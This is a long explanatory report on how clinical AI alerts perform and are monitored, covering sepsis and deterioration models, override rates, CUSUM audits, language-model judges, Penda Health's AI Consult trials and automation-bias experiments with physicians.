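Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the new version would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

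| | Michigan | Portland | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Area under the curve, per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value, sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

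The new version did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7 to 14 percent. The new version still performed fairly well when the team counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used in suspected sepsis).

The third and fourth rows differ so much because they count different things. The per-encounter figure counts a success if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even days earlier. The software scored the median Michigan patient 93 times, so there were many chances for a score to cross. The 12-hour figure measures whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each high score, which is closer to what a nurse finds at the bedside. In an unreviewed preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level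 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. When measured per prediction instead of per patient, the positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to 4 percent and the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

The 5 percent in the earlier example of clinicians A and B is therefore realistic for a sepsis alert, even with the improved model. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first one, which greatly reduces the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value remains low.

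Epic advises against relying on the new version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Between 10 and 30 percent of the sepsis cases at the four sites were in this group, and the study left them out, so the true share of cases caught is below 60 percent.

### April 2020: nurses report too many alerts

The first version was still in use when COVID-19 reached American hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at a threshold of 6 in four health systems, including Michigan's. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

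| Week starting, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled in six weeks. Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, because the patients who stayed away were mostly well enough not to set off alerts. Even if none of them would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the share only to 14 percent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data the model uses.

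Michigan's nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", according to Singh, who heads the health system's committee on clinical AI. The committee paused the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. As far as the published accounts show, the nurses' complaints about volume prompted the decision, rather than any tracking of the model's accuracy.

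The usual explanation is that the model had drifted. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-wrote, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame "spurious alerting" and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a fair sign of bacterial infection. In April 2020 it often meant COVID-19, which the hospital's sepsis routine, including early antibiotics, was not designed to treat.

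This is plausible, but nobody has published the model's accuracy at Michigan before and after. The 24-hospital study, which Singh also co-wrote, appeared four months after the letter and says only that drift could have caused the increase. It did not measure accuracy, and it reports that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger, but staff would have had little use for them if they already knew.

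The Michigan case is somewhat encouraging because nurses noticed that the alerting system had gone wrong and somebody acted on what they said. Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make such reports easy and to tell the person who made the report what happened next. But a 43 percent rise in alerts is obvious. The fault would have been much harder to notice if the number of alerts had stayed the same while fewer of them were correct.

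A chart of daily counts would probably have caught the rise too. The 24 hospitals together averaged 921 alerts a day in the eight weeks before the first case. The control-chart formula that Kassakian and colleagues used in Portland puts the upper limit at 921 + 3 × √921, or about 1,012. The daily average crossed that limit in the week starting on day 14, about a week before Michigan paused its alerts. One hospital's count is smaller and noisier than the total for 24, so a chart might help a single hospital less.

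### How far the override rate moves

Hospitals log overrides automatically, but a rising override rate is a weak signal of drift. In the earlier example, clinician A accepts 80 percent of correct alerts and 6.3 percent of incorrect ones, while B accepts 10 percent of both. If the software still shows each of them 1,000 alerts but the share of correct ones halves from 5 to 2.5 percent, A's override rate rises only from about 90 to 92 percent, and B's stays at 90 percent.

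| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 40 of 50 | 20 of 25 | 5 of 50 | 2.5 of 25 |
| Incorrect alerts accepted | 60 of 950 | 62 of 975 | 95 of 950 | 97.5 of 975 |
| All alerts accepted | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 90% | 91.8% | 90% | 90% |

The model has become half as trustworthy, but A's override rate has risen by less than two percentage points and B's has not changed. With 1,000 alerts and a 10 percent acceptance rate, the number of accepted alerts varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A's drop of 18 is just under two standard deviations, and a hospital that watches many alerts would regularly see drops that large when nothing is wrong.

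The formula for the override rate given earlier, in which h and f are the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect alerts, shows why. The change works out as

rise in override rate = fall in positive predictive value × (h − f)

For A, the discrimination h − f is about 0.74, so a fall of 2.5 points in the positive predictive value raises the override rate by 1.8 points. For B, the discrimination is zero, so the override rate stays the same however much the positive predictive value drifts. The same is true of the kidney alerts in Boston that clinicians overrode every time.

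A hospital would need about 2,400 alerts to detect A's change at three standard deviations, the limit on the Portland control charts. The 24 hospitals in the COVID-19 study averaged about 40 sepsis alerts a day per hospital before the pandemic, so collecting 2,400 would take two months. Real clinicians probably distinguish relevant from irrelevant alerts less well than A. The emergency physicians in Seoul followed 46 percent of relevant alerts and 4 percent of irrelevant ones. At those rates, the hospital would need about 4,700 alerts, which would take four months. If half of the alerts went to people like A and half to people like B, it would need about 9,600, which would take eight months.

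These figures depend on clinicians' habits staying fixed while the model gets worse. If A learned that the alerts had become less reliable and accepted fewer alerts of all kinds, the override rate would rise further. The signal would be clearer, but it would reflect both drift and the change in A's behavior.

The override rate alone doesn't show why overrides rose, even when the rise is large enough to see. If the alerts remain 5 percent correct but A grows tired and accepts only 43 percent of the correct ones instead of 80, A's override rate again becomes 91.8 percent. The hospital should repair the model in one case and help the clinician in the other, but the log looks the same in both. A rise in overrides is therefore a reason to look at some charts.

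### Cases the model misses

Drift can also make a model alert too rarely. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to the record software can change the definition of an item the model uses, much as a new drug number disabled the amiodarone reminder in Boston. If the model no longer recognizes some antibiotic orders, for instance, every score that depends on them falls, and fewer patients reach the alert threshold.

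Suppose this halves both correct and incorrect alerts, so that a clinician sees 500 instead of 1,000, of which 25 are correct. The positive predictive value is still 5 percent. Clinician A accepts 20 of the correct alerts and 30 of the incorrect ones, and so still overrides 90 percent. The other 25 patients with sepsis get no alert, so they do not affect the override rate. Even if a clinician judged every alert correctly, the overrides would not show these missed cases, or the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed in the 2021 validation.

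Staff are also unlikely to complain about it. The number of alerts has halved, which a hospital worried about alert fatigue might well welcome. A count of alerts would reveal a sudden drop, but a gradual one could be mistaken for the effect of a change in the season or the patients.

### Checking what happened to the patients

A hospital can monitor a model directly by identifying which patients developed sepsis and comparing those outcomes with the model's scores, as both validations did. The 2026 study recommends that every hospital do this for itself, because the same model performed so differently at four sites. It adds that hospitals commonly install such tools without this check.

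Repeating the comparison after launch is difficult because the alerts change what happens to the patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, an unreviewed preprint from Michigan, examine models that predict outcomes treatment can prevent. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 50 of those 1,000 would suffer the outcome if nobody intervened. If the staff respond and prevent half of the cases, the records show only 25. The model's apparent positive predictive value falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the same result that the drift in the previous example would produce. A hospital that relied on this figure alone might switch off a model that was helping patients.

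Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

The model's effect is the change it causes in the overall rate of the outcome. It prevents 25 cases among 10,000 patients, so the effect is −0.0025. Dividing by the flagged share of 0.1 gives −0.025, and subtracting that from the observed 0.025 gives the correct value, 0.05.

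The hospital has to calculate the effect from estimates of how much the treatment helps and how many more patients have received it since the model was introduced. Those estimates require good data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The method worked in the team's simulations, where the uncorrected positive predictive value had a relative error of about 65 percent once treatment had become 16 percentage points more common. But it handles only models that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet work for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

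Alerts can also make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 validation counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. The researchers acknowledge this but note that the sepsis rate did not change at any site when the new version replaced the old one.

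Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would avoid both errors, because the model's output could not affect those patients' care. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically problematic once staff depend on the alerts, since patients in the withheld group may be treated more slowly. Hospitals can avoid the problem by running the model silently at first, which Finlayson and colleagues suggest for any new setting. Similarly, when the four health systems in the 2026 study changed versions, they kept the old model running in the background, which made it possible to compare the two on the same patients.

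### Auditing random samples

Ansari and colleagues show that one performance measure, the negative predictive value, stays accurate even when alerts change care, as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. This value is the share of unflagged patients who do not develop the condition. Patients without an alert get the care they would have had anyway, so a hospital can look for missed cases by reviewing the charts of a random sample of them.

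The sample of unflagged stays has to be large. At Michigan, 5.4 percent of unflagged stays involved sepsis. If the model started missing half of the cases it used to catch, that figure would rise only to 6.7 percent, and reviewers would need to read about 1,300 charts to detect the increase at two standard deviations. That takes a long time for a team that also has other models to check.

Samples of flagged patients are more informative because sepsis is more common among them, but a single week's sample still provides little information. If reviewers check 50 alerts a week and expect 6 to be correct, in line with Michigan's 12 percent, an ordinary control chart would have a lower limit below zero. It could not detect a drop even if none of the 50 alerts were correct.

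A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls over time. Each week, the reviewers take the expected number of correct alerts, subtract the number they found, and subtract a small allowance for chance. They add the result to a running total, which never goes below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + expected − found − allowance)

If the positive predictive value has halved, the reviewers will find about 3 correct alerts a week. The table shows five invented weeks of this kind, with an allowance of 1.5, which is half the drop the reviewers want to detect.

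| Week | Correct alerts found, of 50 | Expected − found − 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

With a limit of 5, the chart signals in the fifth week, after 250 reviews. A higher limit would give fewer false signals but take longer to detect a change. The chart does not depend on how bedside clinicians responded, so it works equally well in a hospital where most clinicians are like B.

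Treatments that prevent the outcome also cause problems for a CUSUM chart of a model's calibration. Ansari and colleagues cite simulations by Feng and colleagues in which the chart became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more. They also point out that the chart shows that something has changed, but not by how much.

### Charting disagreement with an automated judge

Reading charts takes clinicians' time, and some developers now use a language model to do part of it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, call such a model an AI judge. It grades another system's output against written criteria. In a November 2026 proposal, they suggest that clinicians recheck a random sample of the graded cases and that the hospital keep a CUSUM chart of how often the clinicians disagree with the judge.

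Their design is meant for AI-written text, such as visit notes, but a hospital could also use it for sepsis alerts. The judge would read many patients' records and decide whether each patient had sepsis, and clinicians would check some of its decisions. A clinician's disagreement with the judge is more informative than an override because the reviewing clinician has time, has to decide every case, and also sees patients for whom no alert appeared.

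Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that people who review only the cases that the judge flags or finds doubtful will never see the problems it fails to recognize. They also want clinicians to review, without knowing the judge's verdict, some cases on which the judge and a human agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

The caution is justified. In one cited study, language models serving as judges were good at detecting false additions to a medical note but little better than chance at detecting removed facts. In another, judges asked to pass or fail answers passed at least 89 percent of those that physicians had rated as unsafe. Like the doctors in Boston, automated judges seem to detect errors more easily than omissions.

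Disagreement could also rise because the clinical system has drifted, because a developer's update has changed the judge, or because the hospital is treating different patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge regrade a fixed set of old cases from time to time. Different answers would show that the judge has changed. Even if the answers stay the same, the judge may grade the new patients' cases badly, so the researchers also want clinicians to review fresh cases.

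The team describes its requirements as proposals that still need testing, and no hospital has yet reported using such a chart. The chart would probably have signaled at Michigan in April 2020, since a judge and a clinician could easily have disagreed about whether a feverish patient with COVID-19 had sepsis. The committee would still have had to work out whether the model, the judge or the definition of sepsis was at fault.

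## Johns Hopkins and Penda Health: AI alerts that clinicians answered

Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) uses machine learning to flag patients who may have sepsis. At five hospitals that used it, clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts.

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied how staff used the tool. Clinicians answer an alert in the tool by confirming or dismissing it. They confirmed 38 percent of the alerts they answered. Out of every 1,000 alerts, they confirmed about 340, dismissed about 550 and left 110 unanswered.

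By the definition that researchers use for drug alerts, this is an override rate of 66 percent, higher than the 52.6 percent in the Boston outpatient audit. But the TREWS log shows that somebody entered a verdict in most of these cases, whereas a click that closes a pop-up doesn't record what the clinician concluded. A doctor can enter "no sepsis" without opening the chart, so 89 percent is an upper limit on the share of alerts that clinicians considered.

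The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, a much lower rate than for TREWS. It attributes the difference largely to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but concedes that the two systems also differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support. Accuracy may also contribute, since TREWS flagged 82 percent of sepsis cases, while the original Epic model caught a third of the cases at Michigan.

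### Faster answers and fewer deaths

Adams and colleagues (2022) examined whether 6,877 patients with sepsis did better when clinicians responded quickly to alerts. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for patient differences. The relative reduction was 18.7 percent. These figures imply that about 17.6 percent of patients died without prompt confirmation and 14.3 percent with it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

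The difference was larger, at 4.5 points, among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk. Earlier antibiotics may explain the benefit. Henry and colleagues found that doctors ordered them 1.85 hours sooner for patients with promptly confirmed alerts than for patients whose alerts they dismissed or did not evaluate.

However, nobody assigned the doctors to respond quickly or slowly, and the two groups of patients probably differed. If a patient has a high fever, low blood pressure and an obvious infection, the doctor may confirm the alert at once and order antibiotics, but might have done so without any alert. If a patient is merely confused and weak, the doctor may dismiss the alert, and the sepsis may become clear only a day later. The second patient is more likely to die because the illness was hard to recognize, but in the comparison that difference looks like a benefit of responding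 promptly.

A short-staffed ward would bias the result in the same direction, since its patients would wait longer for an answer to the alert and for other care. But if doctors answer fastest for the patients who look worst, the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 points. Adjusting for severity removes only the part of these differences that appears in the record.

Even if answering alerts quickly helps patients, that benefit is not the effect of installing TREWS, because clinicians answer some alerts late or not at all, and false alerts take up staff time. To measure the effect of installing it, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the system. The TREWS study was a cohort study, which follows patients without assigning them to treatments, although the commentary calls it a trial. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that several of the researchers had financial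 ties to Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company.

A randomized trial at a single center in Thailand tested a different machine-learning sepsis alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent with standard care. The gap after three hours was 5.5 points. An alert can evidently speed up treatment, although eight points in the first hour is a modest gain.

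### A language model that checks the visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to review and comment on visit notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool.

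With the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in about 60 percent of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases where clinicians did not act on correct advice. The second version, from January 2025, automatically sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

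| Color | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge |

Acknowledging a red alert does not oblige the clinician to change anything, so it is not a hard stop.

Penda made many design decisions to avoid pointless alerts. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so the team rewrote the model's instructions to make that threshold more lenient. Missing vital signs still triggered red alerts. The team also found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new review of a half-finished note, which produced another red alert, and so on. They added the green check mark late in the design process because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning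 was coming.

### Red alerts before and after coaching

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the second version from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The other half worked as before, while the software silently reviewed their visits and logged the alerts they would have seen. The comparison covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 and 18,990).

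Penda's main measure of response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating of any part of the visit was still red. It started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so at first the clinicians who saw the alerts resolved few more problems than those who did not. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and began coaching its staff in March. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly advice. Clinicians also received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

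Coaching did not have a lasting effect on every clinician. The tenth with the highest rates improved, then worsened again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

To see whether care improved, 108 physicians rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main period, which began on March 1, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. According to the paper, this amounts to one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13 percent reduction, that figure implies that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. In February, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4.3 percent, which chance could explain.

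The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappa values of only 0.22 to 0.29. This mostly adds noise, since they didn't know which group they were rating. The greater concern is that they judged the care from the clinicians' notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), and a fuller note can make the same treatment look better justified. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients reported no clear difference: 3.8 percent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better a week later, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, and about 60 percent of patients could not be reached.

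An alert can fail because the clinician never sees it, which may have happened before one death in the study. An infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the model produced several red alerts advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably early in the rollout, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen these. Around the same time, the team watched clinicians at work and learned that the software was too slow to give timely advice, a problem that testing before the launch had not revealed. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

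### The randomized trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

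Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, the value for no effect.

The raw counts slightly favor working without the tool, but the adjusted result favors using it, possibly because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics treat sicker patients, the raw totals are misleading and adjusting them is appropriate, but a result that changes direction is weak evidence of a benefit. The team designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2 to 1 percent, so it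 could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Two other features of the trial would tend to shrink any difference. It began four days after Penda's own rollout ended, in nearly all the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult until that week. Korom and colleagues think the tool had taught its users to avoid common mistakes. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, so it tested the alerts without the coaching that had seemed to make them work.

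Some benefits can also take longer than fourteen days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with helping her recognize a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect. She says that on any other day she would have sent the child home, and the child might then have shown no visible harm within two weeks.

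The improvement in the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) comes from physicians' ratings of 2,000 visit notes. The physicians more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The researchers found no improvement in the particular decisions they examined, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

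### Warnings without a pop-up

Some hospitals have tried to reach staff without interrupting them. CONCERN, an early-warning display for hospital wards, uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk from patterns in nurses' records. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more and add comments, often before the vital signs change. Doctors rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, but both nurses and doctors can see the risk estimate in the record.

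CONCERN deliberately relies on clinicians' own suspicions, a reliance the Michigan researchers saw as a weakness in the Epic model. This can work because the nurse who suspects a problem and the doctor who can order treatment are different people.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the plan for a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns groups of patients instead of individuals. The trial's results, reported in a 2024 preprint, covered 60,893 hospital stays. Patients in the intervention group had a 35.6 percent lower risk of death (hazard ratio 0.644, 95 percent confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). The abstract also reports that their stays were 11.2 percent shorter, but the ratio it gives, 0.914, corresponds to a reduction of 8.6 percent.

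Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 percent, although the protocol had listed them among the bad outcomes that the display should reduce. Because deaths fell, the rise more likely means that staff moved deteriorating patients sooner. But a one-third cut in deaths is a very large effect for a display that nobody has to answer. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, call the design robust but note that other improvement work may have been under way at the same time.

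RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses software that recalculates each patient's Epic Deterioration Index, a score for the risk of getting seriously worse, every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, the software alerts the rapid response team, which treats emergencies at the bedside. Thomas Nahass was the lead author of a study of the system, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The study covered 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals, Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. Mortality among patients with a score above 60 fell from 23.1 percent before the system was introduced to 18.6 percent afterward.

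The adjusted odds of death fell by 18 percent, an odds ratio of 0.82. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.76, so the adjustment accounted for about a quarter of the drop. Patients after the change were apparently less sick, and no adjustment captures all such differences. A before-and-after study also can't separate the alert's effect from anything else that improved in the meantime. The score uses nursing assessments and vital signs, so if the program led nurses to record these more often, more patients might briefly cross 60. Those extra patients would be healthier on average, so mortality in the group would fall even if the program saved no lives.

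The group could check this by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should be similar except for the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design, regression discontinuity, for the same index on four wards of an academic hospital.

Earlier controlled studies of the same idea were discouraging. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, researchers sent real-time deterioration alerts to the rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review's *Real-Time Alerts on Patient Deterioration Do Not Improve Patient Care* reports that 17.8 percent of patients then went to intensive care, compared with 18.2 percent in the control group. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a randomized trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) that sent alerts to the nurse manager. The alerts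 identified patients who were in danger, but sending them changed neither transfers to intensive care nor deaths. A correct alert that reaches a named person can still make no difference, perhaps because the staff already know about the danger or have nothing new to offer the patient.

### Four features that nobody has separated

The systems with good results tend to have few alerts, a named responder, an easy way to answer, and training. The sharpest contrast with less successful systems is in the number of alerts. Amusa and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, that sent each nurse 1.65 alerts per month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly, and mortality among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than before. At two Duke University hospitals, alerts based on a simple score of vital signs appeared 175,357 times, or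 about four times per patient, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86 percent of the alerts, and the rate of death or transfer to intensive care did not change significantly.

The two systems differed in accuracy, wording and what the nurse had to do next, as well as in the number of alerts, so comparing them does not show that fewer alerts get better responses. AI Consult also fits that pattern poorly. It produced 155,450 responses in 20,589 visits, more than seven per visit. Most did not interrupt anyone, but at least a third of visits included a red pop-up. Clinicians complained of alert fatigue in Penda's survey, though every respondent with the tool said it improved care.

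The table lists the closest thing to a separate test of each feature.

| Feature | Systems that have it | Closest thing to a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Few alerts | COMPOSER, RWJBarnabas | None, only comparisons between different systems |
| Named responder | RWJBarnabas, COMPOSER | Alerts sent or withheld in St. Louis, with no change in transfers to intensive care |
| Easy way to answer | TREWS, AI Consult | None, though Penda's clinicians used the on-request version in only 60 percent of visits |
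| Training and coaching | AI Consult | Penda's results before and after coaching |

The evidence is strongest for coaching, because Penda had a comparison group without the tool throughout. The left-in-red rate fell only among the clinicians who received coaching. But during the first month, Penda was also speeding up the software and rewriting the model's instructions, and clinicians were getting used to the tool. A cleaner test would give every clinician the same tool and coach a randomly chosen half, which none of these studies did.

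The control group in the St. Louis study had no alert, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of who receives one. To learn whether a rapid response team responds better than a ward nurse, a hospital would have to send the same alert to one or the other at random.

### Discrimination or compliance

A high response rate would reflect well on clinicians' judgment if they accepted correct alerts much more often than incorrect ones. Clinicians dismissed 62 percent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so they were not simply agreeing with the software. But to know whether they dismissed the right ones, we would need the confirmation rates for patients with and without sepsis. The outcome study compared only patients who had sepsis, so it provides no data on the false alerts that clinicians confirmed.

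Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts from the randomized trial in Kenya. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

Clinicians followed 77 percent of red alerts fully or in part, a higher rate than at most of the hospitals in this report. But the physicians thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 232 outright refusals were mistakes, at least 484 of the 768 decisions to follow the advice were also unjustified in the physicians' view. Since the advice was mostly good, clinicians probably often did one thing the model suggested and left out something that mattered. Like the override rate for drug alerts, the response rate does not show whether clinicians' decisions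 were justified.

The clinicians' responses to the 42 bad alerts are the most important evidence of whether they could tell good advice from bad, but 42 cases are too few for a firm answer. That ability also matters less when the advice is this good. A clinician who obeyed every red alert would follow 918 sound recommendations and 42 unsound ones. Obeying every sepsis alert from a system that is right 5 percent of the time would mean treating 19 patients without sepsis for each one who has it.

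Penda's coaching therefore made sense for this tool, but it rewarded agreement with the model. Clinicians could improve their left-in-red rate and their rank by changing the treatment or the note until the alert was no longer red, whether or not the change was correct. The reduction in treatment errors was 19 to 22 percent when language models graded the visits and 13 percent when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model.

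The score also does not capture problems that the model misses. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red verdict on treatment, so the color was informative. But they also found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits that ended with a green check mark, which tells clinicians they can move on, and no alert had flagged those errors. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30 percent whatever the color.

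## Experiments in which physicians received wrong AI advice

Penda's trial produced too few bad alerts to show whether clinicians can tell bad advice from good. In an experiment, researchers can write as much wrong advice as they need, and they know the right answers. Several teams have run such experiments with doctors, who often followed the wrong advice. This automation bias seems at first to conflict with the fact that doctors dismiss most drug alerts.

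Through the AI Act, EU regulators count on doctors and others to oversee high-risk AI systems, including those in health care, and to reject wrong output. But AHRQ, the US agency that runs PSNet, points out that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

### An invented disease and a meaningless label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and relied on self-reports that they were doctors. Participants' reported professional experience averaged 13 years in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

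The physicians imagined treating a rare disease, the fictitious "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development and not yet proven to work. For each patient, they saw a label, attributed to an AI, of high or low sensitivity to the drug. They decided whether to give the drug, and the screen immediately showed whether the patient had recovered. Each physician treated 60 patients, 30 with each label, and then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

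The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The researchers defined effectiveness as the difference between those rates, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
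|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients the physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug far more often to patients labeled "high" and thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they therefore withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the "low" group.

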